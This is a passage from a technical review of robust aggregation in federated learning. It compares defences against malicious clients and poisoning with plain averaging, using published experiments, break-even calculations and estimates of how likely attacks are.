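The study by Kritharakis and colleagues supplies both numbers. In their own method, loss-based clustering, the server tests every client's model on data it trusts, divides the clients into a low-loss group and a high-loss group, and averages only the low-loss group. On CIFAR-10 without an attack, the plain mean reached 67.31% and loss-based clustering 67.03%, so the premium is 0.28 points. When half of the clients reversed the signs of their updates, the mean fell to 1.94% and the clustering method reached 65.48%, so the protection is 63.54 points. The defence pays if the probability of such an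 attack exceeds

$$\frac{0.28}{0.28 + 63.54} \approx 0.4\%$$

The table repeats the calculation for other rules, and for an attack in which malicious clients train on false labels.

| Defence | Premium | Protection, reversed signs | Break-even | Protection, false labels | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss-based clustering | 0.28 | 63.54 | 0.4% | 33.12 | 0.8% |
| Multi-Krum | 0.67 | 63.52 | 1.0% | 33.28 | 2.0% |
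| Krum | 7.00 | 57.25 | 10.9% | 28.40 | 19.8% |
| Trimmed mean | 0.96 | −0.26 | never | 1.45 | 40% |

The trimmed mean lowered accuracy by almost a point. It gave no protection when attackers reversed signs, because $f$ was set too low for five attackers. Its small gain against false labels is within the variation between runs. An operator who sets $f$ too low can therefore lose accuracy without gaining protection.

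The 0.4% break-even is very rough. The premium of 0.28 points is about one standard error, so it could be zero. It could also be about 1 point, the upper end of a 95% interval for three runs on each side, which would raise the break-even to 1.5%. The figure also depends on the server having 5,000 trusted, labelled images of the right kind, as many as each client had. The clients' data were also alike. The method always divides clients into two groups, so it can exclude honest clients even when nobody attacks, and that would probably reduce accuracy more if the high-loss group held unusual data.

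The attack was also extreme. Half of the clients took part in the attack in every round from the 15th to the 50th, and accuracy fell to 1.94%, far below the 10% that guessing would give. An operator who tests the model would notice this, discard it and train again with a defence. The loss might then be a wasted training run rather than 63 points of accuracy. A small loss is harder to notice. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a service whose model could reach 85% accuracy but reaches only 78% to 82% under attack. Without a reliable benchmark, the provider may believe it can do no better.

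Differences between clients' data raise the break-even probability of attack much more than any of these corrections. Suppose a server in the experiment by Chen and colleagues can either set $f = 4$ or use the plain mean, and that any attack involves four clients. When clients have similar data, setting $f = 4$ loses 2.31 points of accuracy if there is no attack and gains 65.79 if there is one, so it gives higher expected accuracy when the probability of attack is above 3.4%. When their data are very different, the loss is 17.14 points and the gain 44.57, which raises the break-even to 28%.

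### How likely is an attack?

Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, argue that research on attacks assumes far too many malicious clients. Many studies have attackers control 20% or more of the clients. Google's phone keyboard has about a billion installations, so 25% would be 250 million phones. They consider 0.1% realistic for attackers who can only corrupt the data on a device, and 0.01% for those who break into the device and send whatever update they like. They based these figures on surveys and discussions with experts, not on counts of attacks.

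Part of their argument is about cost. They estimate that a physical phone costs about $25, so 100,000 phones, or 0.01% of a billion, would cost $2.5 million. The attacker would also need engineers to keep the malicious code working as the app changed. Someone who controlled that many phones could make money more directly, through advertising fraud or stolen passwords. They assume the service keeps out fake accounts. *XFED* (2026) mentions fake clients as a way to avoid compromising so many real devices, though this is harder when systems verify their clients.

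When very few clients are malicious, most rounds have no attacker. If 0.01% of clients are malicious and the server picks 50 per round, an attacker takes part in about one round in 200. The plain mean did much better in tests with so few attackers than in tests with 20% or more. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy fell from 86.6% to 85.1% when 0.1% of clients corrupted their data, and to 82.9% when 0.01% sent malicious updates. Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that the mean is highly robust in practice. That seems too strong for malicious updates, which lowered accuracy by 10 points on handwritten characters and 9 on shopping records.

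These smaller losses change the break-even probability of attack, above which a defence is more accurate on average than the plain mean. If a defence is as accurate under attack as without one, the break-even is the accuracy it gives up when there is no attack, divided by the accuracy the mean loses to the attack. In the same study, Multi-Krum gave up 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and the median 2.4. Malicious updates lowered the mean's accuracy by 3.7 points, so Multi-Krum beats the mean above a probability of about 11% and the median does so above 65%. Corrupted data lowered the mean's accuracy by only 1.5 points, which is less than the median gives up without an attack, so the median never beats the mean on average.

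Norm-bounding, which amounts to centered clipping around zero, matched the mean's 86.6% accuracy without an attack. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that it also protected as well as more elaborate rules against the attacks they tested. Even when 1% of clients were malicious, the robust rules in their tests lost less than a percentage point of accuracy in most settings. Norm-bounding is therefore a sensible default for a service with very many clients, even if attacks are unlikely.

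Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, agree that idealised tests often overstate the danger. Under more realistic conditions, they found that attacks became less stable and depended more on the data set. But they consider 1% to 10% malicious clients practical, which is between ten and 1,000 times the range that Shejwalkar and colleagues proposed. The higher range may suit smaller services better, since 1% of a keyboard's billion installations would be ten million phones.

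Some of their arguments about random sampling apply only to a single attacker. They calculate that if the server picks a tenth of the clients in each round, an attack lasting five rounds has a 1 in 100,000 chance, which is the chance of picking one particular client five times in a row. If ten of 100 clients are malicious, the server picks at least one of them in 67% of rounds, and the chance of this happening five rounds in a row is about 13%.

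Chen, Zhao and colleagues also surveyed 14 federated-learning platforms. All of them offer FedAvg, and 11 list no protection against malicious updates. These counts don't show how often attacks happen. Developers may leave out defences because the risk is low or, as the survey suggests, because defences are complex and resource-intensive.

Both papers say more about the size of a plausible attack than about its probability, and the break-even formula depends on both size and probability. The probability should also include accidents, since a broken client can send the same harmful update as a malicious one. This matters most for groups of banks or hospitals. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider deliberate attacks unlikely there, because contracts bind the clients and professionals maintain their software. But such a group has at most about 100 members, so a single faulty client makes up about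 1% or more of it.

### Clients with rare data pay most of the premium

The comparison with fire insurance is imperfect because a householder pays to protect their own house, while the accuracy lost through robust aggregation can fall mostly on a few clients.

In the earlier example with eight honest clients at 0 and two at 10, guarding against two attackers raises the average loss by 2. The loss falls by 2 for each of the eight clients and rises by 18 for each of the other two. Everyone gets the protection, but the combined loss of the two clients whose data the server ignores rises by 36, which is more than the net increase of 20 across all ten.

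Most clients gain, so a vote among them or a measure such as the typical client's accuracy would hide the harm. Overall test accuracy can hide it too. With ten equally common classes, a 2-point drop in overall accuracy might mean slightly more mistakes on every class or a 20-point drop on one. To tell which has happened, an operator needs accuracy figures for each class or group of clients.

Excluded clients still use computing power and battery life on training, a burden that accuracy doesn't measure. Han and colleagues point out that removing an honest client's model wastes all of that work.

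Anscombe recommended keeping a record of rejected measurements that might be genuine and reporting them alongside the main result. A server can similarly record which clients its aggregator leaves out. If it leaves out different clients each time, the loss of accuracy is spread widely and looks more like random noise. If it repeatedly leaves out the same ones, the operator has a reason to investigate, because those clients may be attackers or may hold the only examples of something the model should learn.

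Personalisation, in which each client fine-tunes the shared model on its own data, can restore some of the lost accuracy, but only for the clients whose updates the server ignored. A hospital that has treated many cases of a rare disease can adapt its own copy of the model, but the other hospitals will still have a model that never learned from those cases.

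## Does averaging ever lose without an attack, or win under one?

Averaging can lose without an attack if honest gradients contain rare extreme values, some clients' labels are wrong, or clients' models drift apart over many local steps. In experiments, however, the largest gains came from changing how clients train while the server still averaged their updates. Under attack, averaging can beat robust aggregators if the malicious updates are no larger than honest ones.

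### Rare, extreme gradients

For Gaussian noise, the mean is the most precise unbiased rule. If the noise has heavier tails, meaning that extreme values are more common, the median can be more precise. A standard model of such noise is Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom. Its variance is 3 and its density at the centre is 0.368, so with many clients the variances are

$$\text{mean:}\ \frac{3}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{median:}\ \frac{1}{4n \cdot 0.368^2} \approx \frac{1.85}{n}$$

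Under this heavy-tailed noise, the mean needs 162 clients to be as precise as the median of 100 clients, whereas under Gaussian noise it needs only 64. With even heavier tails, the variance is infinite, and a single gradient can outweigh all the others combined.

Lee, Zaheer and Li (2025), in *Efficient Distributed Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, cite evidence that training language models produces heavy-tailed gradient noise, and that ordinary distributed training can then fail to converge. Federated learning may add to the problem, since *Federated learning with heavy-tailed gradient noise and communication noise* (2026) cites experiments in which local steps and differences between clients' data produced heavy tails.

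Lee and colleagues first trained a linear model on artificial data and added random errors to the labels. Without these errors, plain averaging did best. As the tails of the errors grew heavier, it fell well behind methods that clip or rescale gradients. With a squared loss, the gradient is

$$X^\top X\,(w - w^*) - X^\top \xi$$

where $X$ holds the inputs, $w^*$ the true weights and $\xi$ the label errors. A single wild reading from a faulty sensor therefore changes the gradient in proportion to its size, without limit.

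They then trained the language model RoBERTa on ten simulated machines, with no attackers, and tested it on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. The server averaged the updates in every case.

| Method | Average GLUE score |
|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 61.17 |
| Clients clip long gradients | 64.15 |
| Clients use BiClip | 79.12 |
| Clients use Adam | 80.76 |
| Clients use BiClip, and the server applies it to the average | 84.52 |

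BiClip adjusts the magnitude of each entry in a vector separately and keeps its sign. It reduces magnitudes above an upper limit to that limit and raises those below a lower limit to that limit.

Ordinary clipping gained only three points, and about five sixths of that came from a single task, judging how similar two sentences are. The table gives no spread between runs, so the gain may be partly chance. BiClip's gain of 18 points is much less likely to be chance, but cutting off extremes probably explains little of it. On two of the tasks, the best upper and lower limits were equal, so clients used only the sign of each entry. Enlarging small entries, as Adam also does, seems to matter more. The method with the top score was also tuned the most. Lee and colleagues searched 729 combinations of settings for it and 100 learning rates for plain averaging.

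None of these methods protects against Byzantine clients, because the server still averages. Clipping the average afterwards limits the length of the step but not its direction.

Clipping also requires a threshold, and a constant one can bias training. Because a good threshold is hard to find, *Federated Stochastic Minimax Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noises* (2025) instead uses normalisation, which rescales gradients to a standard length. It notes that earlier federated work on heavy tails had used only clipping.

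### Honest clients with wrong labels

A client with wrong labels still follows the protocol, so $b$ is 0 and the mean suits the training objective. But that objective includes the wrong labels, so minimising it doesn't give the best model for correctly labelled test data.

In the example with clients at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, suppose the client at 10 has a faulty sensor. The mean, 4, minimizes the training loss over all five clients, but the best model for the other four is 2.5. Their average loss is 1.75 at the mean and 0.75 at the median, 3, so the median fits the other four clients' data better despite its higher training loss.

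In *FNBench*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) measured this effect on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round. The table gives results for random label errors, at rates that varied from 0% to 80% between clients. The scores are F1, averaged over three seeds. F1 is close to accuracy when classes are equally common.

| Aggregator | Data divided in class-sorted pieces | Dirichlet, $\alpha = 1$ | Dirichlet, $\alpha = 0.5$ |
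|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 38.66 | 54.15 | 44.47 |
| Median | 43.65 | 56.03 | 47.52 |
| Geometric median | 40.17 | 54.32 | 46.10 |
| Trimmed mean | 30.88 | 43.05 | 41.01 |
| Krum | 15.31 | 25.81 | 19.56 |

The median beat the mean by 1.9 to 5.0 points. It did less well when errors were rarer or followed a fixed pattern. Across all 12 combinations of data split and label error on CIFAR-10, the median beat the mean in five, the geometric median in six, and the trimmed mean and Krum in none. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the median lost to the mean every time, once by 21 points with errors of up to 40%.

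The tables don't report the spread between seeds. In *FedTether* (Al-Masri, 2026), another CIFAR-10 study where clients' data differed, the mean's accuracy under a mild attack had a standard deviation of about 5 points. With that much variation, the difference between two three-seed averages would have a standard error of about 4 points, so none of the median's leads is conclusive. The evidence is somewhat better on a collection of news articles, where the geometric median beat the mean by 1.7 to 4.6 points under all four kinds of label error.

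Real labeling mistakes made less difference. On a million clothing photos from online shops, with about 39% of the labels wrong, the mean reached 69.26% accuracy, the geometric median 69.23% and the median 69.00%. Ordinary training settings can also change which method is more accurate. In one CIFAR-10 setup, the geometric median beat the mean by 1.5 points with batches of 128 images but trailed it by 5.0 points with batches of 32.

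As with heavy-tailed noise, changing the clients' training helped more than changing the aggregator. When clients used symmetric cross-entropy, a loss less sensitive to wrong labels, and the server kept averaging, the score in the $\alpha = 1$ column rose from 54.15 to 67.66. Jiang and colleagues found no such gain when errors were rarer.

### Drift over many local steps

In the earlier example of client drift, the best shared model was 0.8, but averaging settled at 0.5 when both clients trained to completion in every round. A common remedy, FedProx, adds a penalty to each client's loss:

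$$\frac{\mu}{2}\left\| w - w_t \right\|^2$$

Here $w_t$ is the shared model at the start of the round, so the penalty discourages clients from moving far from it. In the example, averaging then settles at

$$\frac{4(1+\mu)}{8+5\mu}$$

This is 0.5 without the penalty, 0.62 for $\mu = 1$ and 0.76 for $\mu = 10$. The model gets closer to the optimum, but it moves less in each round. The server still takes the mean. A robust aggregator wouldn't remove the drift, because it would still receive the drifted updates.

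*Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (Mitra, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which averaging was almost no better than each client training alone, even though every client was honest. The clients were four operators training a model to predict how much longer jet engines would last, and their simulated fleets had different types of fault. FedProx closed about 21% of the gap between training alone and training on pooled data, and changing the clients' weights in the average closed about 10%. Sharing most of the network but giving each operator its own final layers closed about 70%. Drift therefore seems to have been a smaller problem than requiring one model to fit every fleet.

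FedProx doesn't reliably beat FedAvg either. In the tests by Jiang and colleagues, it was 6 points better on CIFAR-10 images labelled by crowd workers, with $\alpha = 0.5$, but worse in all 12 settings with artificial label errors on CIFAR-100.

### Attackers who can only change labels

If $\bar u_H$ and $\bar u_B$ are the means of the honest and Byzantine updates, the error of the plain mean is

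$$\left\|\bar u - \bar u_H\right\| = \frac{b}{n}\left\|\bar u_B - \bar u_H\right\|$$

The damage depends on how many attackers there are and how far their average lies from the honest mean. Attackers who can send any update can make that distance as large as they like. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, consider more limited attackers, who can corrupt any number of their own labels but compute and send their updates as the protocol requires. Their example is hackers who mark spam as legitimate mail to mislead a filter.

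In an ordinary classifier, a wrong label has a limited effect. In softmax regression, a simple classifier that outputs a probability for each class, the part of the gradient for class $k$ is

$$(p_k - y_k)\,a$$

where $a$ holds the example's inputs, $p_k$ is the predicted probability, and $y_k$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. The factor in brackets always lies between −1 and 1. However wrong the label is, the whole gradient is at most twice as long as $a$.

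Peng and colleagues assume that the honest loss has a lower limit and a smoothly changing gradient, and that the noise from sampling single examples has limited variance. They also assume that each honest client's gradient lies within a distance $\xi$ of the honest mean, and each poisoned client's within a distance $A$. If a share $\delta = b/n$ of clients is poisoned, then after long training with momentum the average squared gradient is at most of order

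$$\text{mean:}\ \ \delta^2 A^2 \qquad\qquad \text{robust aggregator:}\ \ \rho^2 \xi^2$$

Here $\rho$ is the largest possible ratio of the aggregator's error to the distance of the farthest honest update. The bound for the mean follows from the formula for its error and holds even if most clients are poisoned. For any robust rule, $\rho$ is at least the smaller of $\delta/(1-2\delta)$ and 1. With 30% of clients poisoned ($\delta = 0.3$), this lower bound is 0.75, compared with 0.3 for the mean.

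Peng and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee an error below the order of

$$\delta^2 \min(A^2, \xi^2)$$

unless it can tell which clients are honest. The proof again uses two situations that look identical to the server. The mean reaches this order when $A$ is no larger than the order of $\xi$, which happens if each honest client holds a single class that no other honest client has.

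The earlier lower bound for Byzantine attacks, of order $\delta\zeta^2$, agrees with $\delta^2\xi^2$ when a small share $\delta$ of the clients lies at distance $\xi$ from the mean and the rest are close to it. Here $\xi$ is the largest distance of any honest client from the mean and $\zeta^2$ is the average squared distance, so in this case $\zeta^2$ is about $\delta\xi^2$.

The theorem shows that the mean is optimal up to a constant factor, but it doesn't prove that robust rules do worse on every such problem. In the paper's comparison, the trimmed mean's error is of the same order as the mean's when few clients are poisoned. When honest clients are alike, $\xi$ is near zero, so a robust rule has almost no error, while the mean can still be off by $\delta A$.

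The experiments show how different the clients' data must be. Peng and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST with ten clients, one of which could change each digit $k$ to $9-k$. Their comparison included FABA, which removes the updates farthest from the mean, and LFighter, which groups similar gradients and discards the smaller, denser group. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| $\alpha$ | Labels changed | Mean | Centered clipping | FABA | LFighter | Trimmed mean |
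|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | none | 94.41 | 93.85 | 94.10 | 94.20 | 94.29 |
| 5 | all | 94.15 | 93.82 | 94.23 | 94.37 | 93.71 |
| 0.1 | none | 94.07 | 92.51 | 94.04 | 91.70 | 91.34 |
| 0.1 | all | 83.27 | 83.05 | 94.26 | 94.49 | 80.54 |
| 0.01 | none | 94.56 | 91.64 | 86.78 | 86.81 | 80.08 |
| 0.01 | all | 85.05 | 82.78 | 77.31 | 81.62 | 72.58 |

With $\alpha = 0.01$, where most clients hold little more than one digit, the mean was the most accurate even when the tenth client changed all its labels. With $\alpha = 0.1$, where clients still differ greatly, FABA and LFighter beat the mean by 11 points. The paper gives no spread for these figures, but an 11-point gap is unlikely to be chance.

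Peng and colleagues also compared the rules without an attack, leaving all labels unchanged. The mean was the most accurate at all six values of $\alpha$ they tried, although its lead over the best robust rule was as small as 0.03 points.

When each class was held by a single client, the mean was also the most accurate rule under attack on CIFAR-10. No rule came close to the accuracy reached without an attack, because the poisoned client held every example of one class.

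### Attackers who copy or hide

Byzantine clients can also send exact copies of an honest client's update. No filter can distinguish the copies from the original, so that update counts several times. Karimireddy and colleagues tested this on MNIST in their bucketing paper, with 25 clients, five of them Byzantine. When clients had different data, the mean reached 92.73 ± 0.32% accuracy, centered clipping 91.53 ± 0.06%, the geometric median 78.93 ± 9.27%, the median 64.27 ± 3.70% and Krum 37.33 ± 6.78%. With similar data, all five scored between 90% and 94%.

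Suppose ten honest clients always send +1, ten always send −1, and five attackers copy one of the clients at +1. The mean moves from 0 to 0.2, but the median moves to +1, so the model ignores half of the honest clients in every round. Krum is especially vulnerable because it selects from the tightest group of updates, and identical copies have zero distance between them.

Al-Masri compared three attacks on CIFAR-10. Three of the ten clients were Byzantine, and the honest clients' data differed ($\alpha = 0.3$). In one attack, stealthy attackers keep their updates within the normal spread of honest ones. In the other two, attackers reverse the sign of their updates or replace them with large random noise, as a faulty sensor might. The table gives accuracy in percent over five seeds.

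| Aggregator | Stealthy attack | Reversed signs | Large random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (FedAvg) | 68.1 ± 4.9 | 55.1 ± 10.7 | 9.4 ± 1.6 |
| Geometric median | 60.9 ± 6.2 | 60.2 ± 6.4 | 72.6 ± 2.4 |
| Trimmed mean | 59.0 ± 4.5 | 47.2 ± 1.5 | 9.6 ± 0.6 |
| Median | 49.2 ± 3.4 | 46.9 ± 6.4 | 71.3 ± 2.2 |
| Multi-Krum | 38.7 ± 9.4 | 55.2 ± 5.5 | 72.6 ± 2.1 |
| FedTether | 68.5 ± 5.2 | 60.0 ± 3.7 | 72.4 ± 1.9 |

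Under the stealthy attack, the mean clearly beat the median and Multi-Krum. It also led the geometric median by 7.2 points, which is about two standard errors if the runs are treated as independent. But all methods started from the same model for each seed, so a paired comparison is more informative. Al-Masri compared FedTether with the geometric median this way and found that FedTether led by 4.9 to 10.4 points (95% interval). The mean was almost exactly as accurate as FedTether here, so its lead over the geometric median is probably real too.

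Clients that reversed the signs of their updates did only moderate harm to the mean. If three of ten clients reverse typical updates, the mean keeps its direction but shrinks to about 40% of its length. If half the clients do so, as in the test by Kritharakis and colleagues, the honest and malicious updates roughly cancel.

Large random noise reduced the mean's accuracy to the level of guessing. The trimmed mean failed too, presumably because it was set to cut fewer than three values at each end. The other robust rules removed the noise easily.

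FedTether, Al-Masri's own method, did well in all three cases. It measures each update's squared distance from the coordinate-wise median and reduces an update's weight only if that distance is far above the typical one. If no update is that far away, the result is exactly FedAvg, so the method loses no accuracy.

That holds only while honest clients stay below the threshold. With the published settings and updates of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, FedTether gives the fifth client almost no weight and returns 2.5. If that client is honest, this is the same error as the MM-estimator's.

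### Why the size of an update matters

The mean can keep good test accuracy under attack and still be unsafe. In the jet-engine study, Mitra and colleagues had one operator train the model to miss failures whenever certain sensor values appeared. With plain averaging, the attack succeeded 94.9% of the time, while accuracy on ordinary data hardly changed. Krum reduced the success rate about tenfold.

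To ruin overall accuracy, attackers generally need many clients or large updates. Suppose $b$ attackers each send the honest mean with its sign reversed and multiplied by $c$. The server's average is then

$$\bar u = \frac{(n-b) - c\,b}{n}\;\bar u_H$$

With six attackers among 20 clients and $c = 0.1$, the average is 0.67 times the honest mean, so training slows but continues in the right direction. Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, point out that plain averaging can handle this version of the attack, and they class copying and stealthy attacks as noise within the honest range. Their own tests use a much larger multiplier, which would be 7 in this example. The average then becomes −1.4 times the honest mean, and each step moves the model in the wrong direction.

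Capping the length of each update limits the damage it can do, but Wang and colleagues found that centered clipping could still fail against large malicious updates when clients' data differed greatly or many clients were Byzantine.

If update length is not limited, a single attacker among 20 clients can reverse the server's step by sending an update that points opposite to the honest mean and is more than 19 times as long.
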